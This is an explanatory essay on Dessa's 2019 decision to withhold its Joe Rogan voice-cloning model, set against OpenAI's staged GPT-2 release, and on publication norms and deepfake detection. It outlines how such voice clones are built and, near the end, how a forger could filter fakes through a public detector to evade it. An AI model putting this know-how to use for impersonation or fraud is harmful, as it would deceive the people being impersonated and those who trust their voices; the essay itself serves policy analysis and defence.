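# Dessa's decision to withhold its Joe Rogan voice model, and publication norms for generative AI

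## What did Dessa build, and what did it keep back?

Voice cloning generates speech that sounds like a particular person, either from typed text or from another speaker's voice. In May 2019 Dessa, a machine-learning company in Toronto, published unusually convincing recordings, in the voice of the American comedian and podcaster Joe Rogan, of things he had never said. Dessa called the system RealTalk. The company declined to release the model, code or training data because others might use them for fraud, harassment and impersonation.

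That refusal made a speech demonstration into a case about publication norms, the shared expectations about what researchers release, when and to whom. Machine-learning researchers were used to openness, and Dessa later acknowledged that they might find its decision "extreme" or unfair. But that openness had already made much of what RealTalk needed public, so it matters what Dessa still had left to withhold.

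### The Rogan recordings

Four founders started Dessa in 2016 as DeepLearni.ng. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the company built machine-learning applications for large firms, including credit card payment systems with Scotiabank. Speech was not its main business. Three of its engineers, Hashiam Kadhim, Joe Palermo and Rayhane Mama, made RealTalk. *Aping Joe Rogan*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes it as their independent project.

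According to Futurism's *This AI That Sounds Just Like Joe Rogan Should Terrify Us All*, Dessa unveiled the voice on a Wednesday, which makes the date 15 May. In the clips, the fake Rogan announces an all-chimpanzee hockey team, recites tongue-twisters and wonders whether he is living in a simulation. Dessa also set up a website with eight short clips, some real and some synthetic, and invited visitors to tell them apart.

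Journalists did so with mixed results. The reporter for Vice's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds So Real It's Scary* got seven of the eight right. HotHardware's reporter, in *Dessa Clones Joe Rogan's Voice With AI*, got six after replaying several clips, and Gizmodo's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds Eerily Like the Real Thing* reports a failing grade. This is a sample of only three, and all of them knew that some of the clips were fake. Still, the two better scores suggest that an attentive listener could hear a difference, which The Batch identified as one of rhythm and intonation. HotHardware's reporter thought a single clip on social media would easily fool people if they had no real recording to compare it with. Voice cloning already existed, as Axios pointed out at the time, but this level of quality was new. A synthetic Ellen DeGeneres voice that Axios had featured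 a month earlier still sounded robotic.

Rogan reacted calmly. On 17 May he tweeted, "This could become a real problem," and added that he was flattered. On Instagram he called the chimpanzee recording "terrifyingly accurate" and wrote that there had long been enough public recordings of him for people to make him say anything they wanted.

### How RealTalk turned text into speech

Dessa described the model's design in one sentence of a later post, *We Just Created The Deepest Deepfake Yet. Here's Why* (2019). An "attention-based sequence-to-sequence" model converted text into a spectrogram, and a modified version of WaveNet, a neural network that generates audio, converted the spectrogram into sound. Google researchers had published Tacotron 2, a system with the same two parts, in December 2017. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and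 colleagues, 2017) explains each step.

A spectrogram charts how much energy a sound has at each frequency at each moment. Shen and colleagues cut a recording into overlapping windows of 50 milliseconds, starting a new one every 12.5 milliseconds, and measured the energy of each window in 80 frequency bands. They spaced the bands on the mel scale, which follows human hearing and gives more detail to the low frequencies that make speech intelligible. A second of speech becomes 80 columns of 80 numbers, or 6,400 numbers, compared with 24,000 samples in a second of the system's audio. The smaller representation is easier for a network to predict.

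The first network takes the letters of a sentence as input. Its encoder turns each letter into a list of numbers that also reflects the neighbouring letters, because a letter's sound depends on them. A decoder then produces the spectrogram one column at a time, using the previous column as part of its input. For each new column, a mechanism called attention computes how much weight the decoder should give each part of the encoded sentence, so that the speech follows the text. Google's version also keeps a running total of the weight each part has received, which makes the decoder less likely to skip or repeat a phrase. With each column, the network also estimates the probability that the sentence is over, and it stops once that probability passes one half.

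A spectrogram cannot be played directly because it records energy but discards phase, the alignment of the sound waves. A vocoder, in this case the modified WaveNet, has to fill in the phase as it generates the sound wave from the columns of the spectrogram. Listeners gave Google's finished system an average of 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.58 for professional recordings.

Training adjusts the numbers inside both networks, called model weights, until their output matches real recordings. Anyone who has the weights and code to run them can use the model without collecting recordings or paying for training. In RealTalk's case, they could generate speech in Rogan's voice from any text they typed.

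Dessa's engineers produced them from eight hours of clean audio with transcripts, divided into about 4,000 clips of Rogan saying one sentence each. Dessa says the clips were 7 to 14 seconds long, but eight hours over 4,000 clips averages 7.2 seconds, so at least one of these figures must be imprecise. Google had used 24.6 hours from a professional speaker. Rogan was a convenient target because he had released nearly 1,300 episodes by then, according to The Verge's *This AI-generated Joe Rogan fake has to be heard to be believed*, many of them over two hours long. Dessa also published a spectrogram of one RealTalk sample with short, long and deep breaths marked on it, and explained that the engineers had added intonation because Rogan's speech in the training data was much flatter than the sample.

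### How much could an outsider have repeated?

At launch Dessa released little besides the audio. Vice reported that the company would not release any models, source code or datasets, and Axios reported that it had published no technical details but promised some within days. Dessa published a technical overview that summer, and the later post added an outline of the design and the size of the dataset. The company kept the weights, the code and the prepared recordings private.

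Both the design and working code for it were therefore public. One of the better-known public versions of Tacotron 2 came from Mama, one of RealTalk's three engineers. The project dates from 20 December 2017, seventeen months before RealTalk, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It covers both the spectrogram network and the WaveNet vocoder, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code. It is on the code-hosting site GitHub under the account Rayhane-mamah, which also hosts the code for a later paper, Hazami, Mama and Thurairatnam's *Efficient-VDVAE* (2022). The Tacotron 2 project came without weights; according to its instructions, trained models would follow "at a later date". Dessa did not say in its post whether RealTalk was based on this code, though it would be surprising if Mama had started from scratch.

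Two years later, Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021) at Offenburg University in Germany tested how far a computer science graduate with no background in speech synthesis could get with public tools and one graphics card. For *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, they trained NVIDIA's open version of Tacotron 2 on recordings of Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, and used a vocoder that NVIDIA had already trained. With nearly 19 hours of audio, they judged the result almost indistinguishable from Merkel's voice, and ten hours worked nearly as well. At five hours the model began to mispronounce words but still sounded good overall. At two hours about half the sentences were obviously artificial, and at one hour nothing was usable. Dessa used eight hours of audio, which is well within the range that worked.

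The group then cloned a professor's voice from about three hours of recordings and played real and fake clips to 102 people, who identified only 37% of the fakes. The 37% figure somewhat overstates the quality of the clones. The researchers had added noise, reverb and other effects to the clips, partly to imitate phone calls and voice messages, and the listeners also mistook many real clips for fakes. Overall, they classified 43% of all clips correctly.

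This suggests that a competent programmer willing to transcribe several hours of podcast could probably have made a recognisable imitation of Rogan's voice in 2019. It would have been harder than it was for the German group, whose graphics card only went on sale in 2020. Matching RealTalk would have been harder still, because people were impressed by its polish, and a one-sentence description of the design does not explain how to achieve that. Dessa told the press that making such a model perform well took "technical expertise, ingenuity, computing power and data".

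So the refusal withheld only refinements from skilled people, since the basic technique was already available to them. It made much more difference to people who could run a finished program but not train one, and it mainly denied them Rogan's voice. The weights would also have given people a head start on training other voices. When Barnekow and colleagues started from a model trained on a different speaker in a different language, their network began to match letters with sounds after 5 to 10 passes through the data, instead of the 400 to 500 they would normally have expected. But their starting model was a public one from NVIDIA, so Dessa was not the only possible source of that head start.

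### Dessa's reasons, and "at this time"

Dessa's May announcement listed ways the technology could be misused, and Maxim's *Joe Rogan Responds To His Eerily Accurate AI-Generated Robot Impersonator* reprinted the list. Spam callers might pose as someone's mother or spouse to get personal information. People might imitate a voice to bully or harass. An impostor might get into a high-security area by imitating a government official, and someone might use a fake recording of a politician to manipulate an election or set off unrest. Dessa also listed benefits, among them automatic dubbing, better speech devices for people with disabilities, and a workout app with a pep talk from Arnold Schwarzenegger.

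Dessa's other reason was that the public should hear about the technology first. In a passage that Cheat Sheet quotes, Dessa wrote that speech synthesis of this kind would "be inevitably built" and that it wanted to start a conversation about it. If that is right, withholding one model can only delay the technology, and the value of the delay depends on what people do in the meantime. Dessa expected the delay to be short, since it thought that within a few years a few seconds of audio might be enough to clone anyone's voice. Its plan for that time, as far as it had one in May, was to raise public awareness.

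Vice reported that Dessa would not release its materials "at this time", and HotHardware that it was not doing so "at the moment". Both phrases are the reporters' paraphrases, but two outlets are unlikely to have invented the same qualifier, so Dessa probably did present the decision as provisional. It is much less clear what would have led Dessa to reverse it. In the press coverage, Dessa did not give a release date, promise to release once detectors reached some level of accuracy, or offer access to vetted researchers. The closest thing to a condition is HotHardware's summary of the company's approach, which was to make the public aware and then see where the discussion went, and nobody outside Dessa could have told whether that condition had been met.

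### The Rogan video and the sale to Square

Soon after the launch, New York Times reporter David Barstow emailed Dessa to ask whether it had considered adding synthetic video to the voice, which it had. The Times filmed the engineers at work for an episode of its documentary series The Weekly. TheTVDB's *Fake Believe* lists the episode as first airing on 24 November 2019, and the synopsis says Rogan "unwittingly" provided the inspiration.

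In the finished video, a fake Rogan announces that the podcast will end on 24 December, ten years to the day after its first episode. The voice came from the same RealTalk model. The engineers made the face with FaceSwap, a technique already familiar in the field, which needed an actor of similar build and one good video of Rogan. Combining the face and voice was the hardest part, because the actor had to match his lips and expressions to existing audio. The first time an actor got the lip movements right, he stared at one spot without blinking. Dessa concluded that a deepfake good enough to fool everyone was still very hard to make, though it did not expect that to last.

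Dessa's post about the video survives as a republication on the engineering site Wevolver, where it is wrongly dated 11 August 2019. The post places the video six months after the project with Barstow began and refers to an article from "earlier this fall". It also mentions that a Times article by Cade Metz, on Dessa's work on detecting deepfakes, appeared the same day as the post. A syndicated copy of Metz (2019), *Internet companies prepare to fight the 'deepfake' future*, went up in Manila at 5:41 a.m. on 25 November, which was the afternoon of 24 November in New York. The documentary also aired on 24 November, so Dessa almost certainly published the post that day.

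The correct date shows how Dessa's position had changed in half a year. Dessa now wrote that it "will not be sharing the model, code or data", dropping the earlier qualifier "at this time". It defended the decision by arguing that tools for fake audio and video were more dangerous than GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI was releasing in stages that year. It did publish software for detecting fakes, and it wanted as much publicity as it could get. The original Rogan clips had drawn more than two million views and coverage from over 20 countries, and Dessa called the documentary "the ultimate soapbox". It admitted that it had worried the engineers would come across as "evil geniuses", and that it had hurried because it expected others to be working on the same thing.

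The American payments company Square (2020) announced on 7 February that it had bought Dessa for an undisclosed price. Square praised Dessa's work on detecting deepfakes and called fake audio and video a growing fraud threat, but it did not mention RealTalk.

By 2022, two of the people involved, Mama and Dessa co-founder Ragavan Thurairatnam, were publishing again, now from Square's Cash App Labs. Maxim's *This Creepy, Ultra-Realistic Joe Rogan Deepfake Is the First of Its Kind* credits Thurairatnam with the post about the video. He, Mama and Louay Hazami had built a more efficient image generator and tested it on several collections of photographs, including some of faces. This time they released both the code and the trained models. The risk was smaller because, by their own account, the system could not yet produce good high-resolution pictures. Still, the release suggests that Dessa had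 refused because of concerns about cloned voices and video, rather than because it objected to releasing generative models in general.

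## How did Dessa's refusal differ from OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2?

Three months before Dessa introduced RealTalk, the San Francisco lab OpenAI had also announced a generative model and withheld most of it. Dessa expected people to compare the two, and in November 2019 it denied that its refusal was "just a rehashing" of OpenAI's decision. The plainest difference was that OpenAI came to plan on releasing its model unless it found a reason to stop, and spent months looking for one, while Dessa planned to withhold its model and never described what would change its mind.

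### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, so it can continue any passage a user gives it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the full version has 1.5 billion parameters (model weights). On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described the model in *Better language models and their implications* and released a version with 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld three larger versions, the training code and the dataset. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse.

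OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It did not announce a plan to release the model in stages until May, when it released a version with 355 million parameters, reasoning that many groups could already train something as capable. It also published a large collection of text from all four versions, so that outsiders could study the output of models they could not run. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model on 5 November, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

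OpenAI withheld GPT-2 only partly out of fear of misuse. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane, who interviewed its staff for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, that the decision was also "a symbolic thing". Staff thought publication norms would have to change within about five years, and wanted to start changing them before much depended on them. They also wanted to act before Google did. In January, Google researchers had listed the generation of "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system, and OpenAI expected Google to release such models in the ordinary way. Dessa later cited a similar wish to act first as a reason for hurrying with its Rogan video.

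### What OpenAI checked before releasing the rest

OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger GPT-2 models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well GPT-2's output could be detected after the model was trained further on specialised material. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the standard agreement, under which partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and sent it any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

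OpenAI's staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few with explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had started writing the code. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning probably attracted some of the attention the company was worried about. They also conceded that this kind of monitoring would miss governments and skilled criminal groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Their finding of "minimal evidence of misuse" therefore applies mostly to amateurs.

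For the Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain prompted three versions of GPT-2 with the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They cleaned the stories automatically and showed them to 200 people per version, who rated how believable, accurate and clear they were. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. In an earlier test with hand-picked stories, readers found those from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, about as often as a real Times article.

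OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on a test set that was half human text and half GPT-2 text, but it would raise many false alarms where synthetic text is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 articles on a website were synthetic, and the detector was wrong about 5% of the time on both genuine and synthetic articles, it would catch nine or ten of the fakes and wrongly flag about 50 genuine articles. In its August announcement, OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist manifestos and speeches, and it produced propaganda that mostly kept to the intended ideology. An existing detector missed most of it.

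The experiments found that GPT-2's text was persuasive, adaptable and hard to police, which weighed against release. OpenAI wrote in August that the results on readers' trust made it "generally more cautious", in the same post that released the 774-million version. In November, it argued that the full model added little credibility to what was already public. This was true, but only because the August release had been the larger step. The argument for release depended more on the lack of visible misuse, the useful applications people had found, and others' ability to build the model anyway.

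### The critics, and two student replications

Many machine-learning researchers suspected that OpenAI's decision was a publicity stunt, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Shevlane argues that the suspicion arose because a powerful new capability brings a lab both risk and scientific credit, so it is hard to warn about the risk without seeming to claim the credit. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had itself held back the larger versions of a similar model called Grover, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The phrase "too dangerous to release", which Dessa later repeated, came from press coverage, not from OpenAI's announcement.

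OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them. On that reasoning, the staged release was useful as practice whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. Clark was warier in a 2024 retrospective that Willison (2024) quotes, where he called it "a big problem" to use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

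Others objected that withholding the model harmed research. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that outsiders could not fully verify OpenAI's results. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that the policy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own text. Solaiman and colleagues answered that releasing a model also enables misuse, and that defences are not impenetrable. Their experiments support a better answer, which is that for detection, at least, researchers needed the models' text more than their weights. A detector based on RoBERTa, a public model that does not generate text, consistently beat one of equal capacity based on GPT-2. The RoBERTa detector had to be trained on examples of the larger models' output, but OpenAI had been publishing those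 since May.

The most practical complaint was that withholding GPT-2 was futile. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to allow time for discussion. Two groups of students soon tried to reproduce it.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) promised to release it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He had spent around 200 hours on the project, with no previous experience of this type of network, and Google had given him free computing power he later valued at about $43,000. Clark called him and explained how propagandists might use such a model, which worried Leahy but did not quite persuade him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research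 Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important for AI labs to feel free to take their time over a release because later systems might be far more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private. It had turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's, so he was protecting the norm of careful release rather than withholding a dangerous tool.

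On 22 August, Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, his fellow student at Brown, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which they had built by adapting Grover's public code. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of the computing at about $50,000 and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that an overwhelming number of others could do the same, so people working on defences might as well have the model too. On standard tests, the students' model was generally a little worse than OpenAI's full model but better than the 774-million-parameter version. The students had emailed the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and received no reply. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that their reconstruction of the training data was being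 downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. By November, anyone could download a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding, and a senior employee admitted to Shevlane that this contributed to the final release. Shevlane estimates that the policy kept comparable models from malicious users for about four to seven months. This was partly because others cooperated. The AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back their larger models, although AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk. NVIDIA published code for training a much bigger model but not its weights.

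### The two decisions side by side

| | OpenAI and GPT-2 | Dessa and RealTalk |
|---|---|---|
| What was released | Four versions of the model, ending with the full one; sample text; a detector | Audio clips, a video, a technical outline and tools for detecting fakes, but no model, code or data |
| When | February, May, August and November 2019 | Clips in May 2019, outline that summer, video in November |
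| To whom | The public, with the larger versions going to research partners first | The public; no announced access to the model for outside researchers |
| Evidence gathered | Forum monitoring, reader surveys, detection tests, trials with extremist text | Audience figures and press coverage; no announced study of misuse |
| What would end the restriction | Release planned unless partners' findings or misuse of smaller versions changed it | No stated condition |

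OpenAI's condition was also vague, since the company never specified how much misuse would stop a release. But it published its evidence, so outsiders could argue about whether that evidence justified the next step.

Dessa could not simply have copied OpenAI's staged release, because a weaker version of RealTalk would still have imitated Joe Rogan, who had not consented. A small version of GPT-2 writes worse text on every subject, so releasing it carries less risk, and a lab can learn something from the release about how people will use a larger version. Dessa could more easily have adopted other parts of OpenAI's approach. It could have lent the model to a few detection researchers under an agreement like OpenAI's, or given them a large set of labelled fake clips without sharing the model. However, OpenAI's agreements took "extensive negotiation", which was a lot to expect of a side project.

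### Is a cloned voice more dangerous than generated text?

Dessa argued that its tools could easily be used "to scam people as individuals, or disrupt democracy on a mass scale". Someone spreading disinformation with GPT-2, by contrast, would have to build many fake news websites and attract readers to them. When Dessa wrote this, almost certainly on 24 November, the full GPT-2 had been public for 19 days. Dessa still described OpenAI's policy as a staged release announced earlier that year, and did not mention that it had ended. OpenAI had not found much misuse, which Dessa could have cited to support its claim that text was less dangerous. Nor did it use the completed release as an example of how a company might study a risky model and then reconsider.

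The argument is strongest for fraud. A caller needs only one person who trusts the voice, not a website or an audience. Generated text can also reach individuals directly, through the phishing emails that OpenAI had worried about, but a fraudster can already write an email and usually cannot imitate the voice of a victim's boss. Dessa did overstate how easy voice cloning was in 2019. A good clone still took hours of clean recordings, so executives and celebrities were at risk of being imitated well before most people's relatives. The claim about democracy is weaker, because a fake recording of a politician needs an audience just as a fake article does.

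One fraud seemed to prove the point before RealTalk was public. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he sent it. The Wall Street Journal based its report, *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), on an account from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. According to Gizmodo, the victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice. He grew suspicious only when the thieves asked for more money. He phoned his real boss, and the impostor called while they were still talking.

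The evidence that software produced the voice is thin. In a Washington Post story carried by the NZ Herald, a spokeswoman for the insurer, Euler Hermes, spoke of "the software" as a fact, but she acknowledged that nobody had recorded the call, so experts had no audio to examine. Packet Storm's *Forget email* says only that the insurer "believes" the criminals used commercial voice software. There is some reason to doubt it, because RealTalk's quality still seemed new two months later and a live conversation is harder to fake than a prepared clip. The caller could have been a good human mimic. If so, the fraud would still show that a familiar voice on the phone can be enough to obtain a large sum, but the criminals would not have needed AI to do it.

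*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, provides a much later test for text. It describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign that had used ChatGPT, a far more capable writer than GPT-2. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, with local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Those employees seem to have written much of what the centre published. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but mostly to write reports for their superiors. The Iranian group invented journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names.

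This largely supports Dessa. Seven years later, fluent text was easy to generate, but the operators were still putting their effort into the fronts, staff and false identities that would get it read. Dessa was wrong about one detail, because the Iranian group reached the readers of existing outlets and did not have to build an audience from nothing. The evidence is also incomplete, because OpenAI can see and ban accounts on its own service but cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded, which is how anyone would have used GPT-2 after November 2019.

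## Does responsible disclosure suit generative models?

OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where it means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Dessa also called its approach to RealTalk responsible, according to HotHardware. But the practice depends on someone being able to fix the problem, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Responsible disclosure is therefore a poor defence of withholding a voice model. The lack of a fix also weakens the security argument for publishing one, which is that publication helps defenders.

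### Why the practice works for software

A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser tells the company that makes it, waits for a patch, and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this often makes people safer. The company can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Secrecy would not protect users for long, because software flaws are plentiful and attackers can find them on their own.

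They contrast this with a flaw in locks. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure" within weeks of the GPT-2 announcement. It argued that responsible disclosure always ends in publication, but OpenAI had given no date or plan for publishing. EFF also argued that there was no vendor to notify, because the weakness lay in society, so the public had to know about it. It said delay would not reduce the danger, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while public understanding lagged behind.

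The complaint about dates was fair in February 2019, and OpenAI answered it by releasing the full model in November. It applies better to Dessa, which never set a date. EFF was mostly right about vendors too, though some organisations could have acted on a warning about cloned voices. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, point out that callers in the US could easily fake a relative's number, which phone companies could have made harder. EFF went too far in claiming that no delay could help. A few months is long enough for a company that has been warned to start requiring staff to phone back before they send money.

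Experts who spoke to Axios for *Computer science's public safety question* suggested looser versions of responsible disclosure. A lab could wait until it had a countermeasure ready, or it could publish its results without the code or training data. Dessa's choice was close to the second option.

### Would RealTalk have helped attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe call this the offence-defence balance of knowledge. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so an unfavourable balance does not by itself justify withholding something.

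The answer depends partly on what attackers would have had anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers already had most of RealTalk's design, since Google had published the method and others had published working code. A government agency could have built a finished model, but most people with a grudge could not, and Shevlane and Dafoe advise against judging only by the most capable wrongdoers. They expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have produced it. For RealTalk's weights, that zone includes anyone who can run a program but not train a model.

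The risk of releasing the weights also depends on what else an attacker would need. Faking Rogan would take only a computer and a script, while imitating a company's chief executive would still require recordings of that person and the skill to retrain the model. A release would therefore have put Rogan at the greatest risk. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told Axios that one reason to suppress a result would be that it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. The weights nearly fit that description, because anyone can copy a file, however much work went into making it.

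Defenders would have gained less. They already knew that software could clone voices, and Axios (2019) had covered the search for detection methods a month before RealTalk. With the weights, they could have generated unlimited fakes to train detectors, but a large set of samples would have served nearly as well, as with GPT-2.

Using a detector once it exists is the greater difficulty. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the fraud against the British energy firm, in which the caller sounded like the victim's boss. Even an accurate detector would have had to monitor phone calls, use a lot of computing power and sometimes flag innocent conversations. The fraud exploited people's trust in familiar voices, but that trust is also useful because people need to recognise each other by voice. Companies and families would each have to change this habit separately, much as they would each have to replace their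 own locks.

By these criteria, releasing the weights would have helped attackers more than defenders, so Dessa had good reason to withhold them. Shevlane and Dafoe are more tentative about AI in general; they conclude that publication probably harms security in "a significant fraction of cases".

### Should it matter that someone else will publish?

Dessa thought speech synthesis of this quality was inevitable. Researchers often cite inevitability as a reason to publish, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject that argument. They want researchers to ignore the chance that another group will publish the same work, and to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Otherwise each lab can justify publishing by pointing to the others, even if all of them would prefer that nobody published.

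The GPT-2 case partly supports them. Several groups held back similar models, and Connor Leahy did so to protect the norm of careful release. But the two Brown University students published theirs. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, in which some researchers ignore an agreement and gain an advantage over those who keep it. A lab that is alone in withholding a model gives up the benefits of release and may gain little safety, so it has to guess to some extent what others will do.

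Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a publication adds little to what is already public. This rule is too strict, because the Tacotron 2 code that Mama put on GitHub in 2017 would stay public even if a new norm changed what labs publish in future. If Dessa had ignored that code, RealTalk's design would have looked much more sensitive than it was. The argument does not apply to the finished model, because the public code could not produce Rogan's voice by itself.

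### Did the publicity help fraudsters?

Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three ways research can help malicious people. A product hazard is software that someone with little technical skill can use to do harm. A data hazard is material, such as code, model weights or detailed instructions, that helps people with some skill. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity alerts malicious people to a method they had not considered. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of voice cloning for phishing.

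Dessa released no voice software, and the outline it published added little to the data hazard. But the company sought attention, and its announcement listed possible frauds.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe how a capability comes to cause lasting harm, using voice cloning as their example. Malicious people first have to know about it and believe that it works. A scammer may need to convince a superior that it is worth the cost, and a recording as good as Dessa's would help. Then they have to put it to use, which is easier if they can hire the right people, reproduce the system from public material and fit it into an existing operation, which phone scammers already had. Finally, they will stop using it unless it makes money. Once a tool is easy to use and profitable, it is very hard to take away, so Ovadya and Whittlestone compare growing access to a ratchet.

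Dessa made the capability harder to use by withholding its model, but the clips it released made the capability better known. The company said it meant to raise awareness, and HotHardware quotes its call for a public conversation about speech synthesis "that must be had". Ovadya and Whittlestone recognise that researchers can reduce an attention hazard by being careful about what they tell the press, but that phone companies and online platforms may not build defences until the public is worried.

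The publicity probably did little to help criminals. If the thieves who called the British energy firm in March did use software, they had the idea before Dessa announced anything. Vice mentioned at the time that Lyrebird, another voice-cloning company, needed only a few minutes of audio. The publicity's benefit is harder to judge. Someone who has heard a fake Rogan is no safer on the phone unless they have another way to check who is calling.

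Lyrebird had found an alternative to openly releasing a model or withholding it. It required users to speak particular phrases rather than upload any recording, which made it harder to clone someone's voice without their consent. Dessa could not have added that safeguard to the Rogan model, because it had trained the model without his involvement.

### Dessa's detector

In September 2019 Dessa released an open-source program for detecting synthetic speech. Co-founder Ragavan Thurairatnam said in Axios' *Revenge of the deepfake detectives* that the company felt a responsibility to provide an antidote after making the Rogan voice. Dessa also stood to gain, because users had to download a free Dessa platform to set up the detector.

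The program checks a clip's spectrogram for signs of forgery. Dessa trained it on data from a public challenge, described in *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), that encourages researchers to protect systems that identify people by voice. Dessa used the "logical access" part of the data, which contains real speech, computer-generated speech and recordings converted from one voice to another. Dessa's *DeepFake Audio Detection Tutorial* calls the pretrained version a "simple baseline model" and reports 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.58 on the test set.

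Accuracy is the share of all clips that the detector labels correctly. F1 measures how well it handles one kind of clip, for example the real ones. It combines precision (how many of the clips labelled real are real) with recall (how many of the real clips get that label):

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + errors)

At 85% accuracy, the detector mislabels 150 of every 1,000 clips, counting both kinds. An F1 score of 0.58 then means that it correctly labels about 104 clips of the kind chosen for the F1 score. That kind therefore makes up between 104 and 254 of every 1,000 clips, depending on how many of the 150 errors belong to it, so it must be the rarer kind.

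In the ASVspoof data that means the real clips, because there are about nine fakes for each one. If Dessa kept that balance, about 100 of every 1,000 test clips were real, and the detector recognised nearly all of them. But it also labelled about 150 of the 900 fakes as real. More than half the clips it labelled real were therefore fake, which is why the F1 score is so low. Its 85% accuracy is also lower than the 90% a program would have scored by labelling every clip fake.

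Because the two scores are rounded, the detector could have rejected up to about 5% of the real clips. That matters because Dessa hoped such a system could one day fit into "the real-world infrastructure powering our phones", according to *The company behind the fake Joe Rogan voice recording releases a tool*. Almost all callers are genuine, so the system would have the same problem with false alarms as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. Dessa also tested the detector on RealTalk, but the tutorial gives no score for that test.

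Thurairatnam admitted to Axios that a determined forger could use the code to make fakes that the detector would miss. He thought the chance of better detectors outweighed this risk. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the State University of New York at Albany, thought the code would help both sides, but "probably more for making better generators".

An experiment with the text generator Grover gives Lyu's worry some support. As Shevlane and Dafoe recount, its developers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, and the remaining ones were harder to detect. A forger could do the same with Dessa's detector. If it missed one fake in six, six versions of a clip would probably include one that passed. But the Grover team found that their detector recovered when they trained it on many of the articles that had got through. So Lyu was right about a public detector that never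 changes, though Thurairatnam's "starting point" could still be useful to defenders who retrained it and kept their version private.

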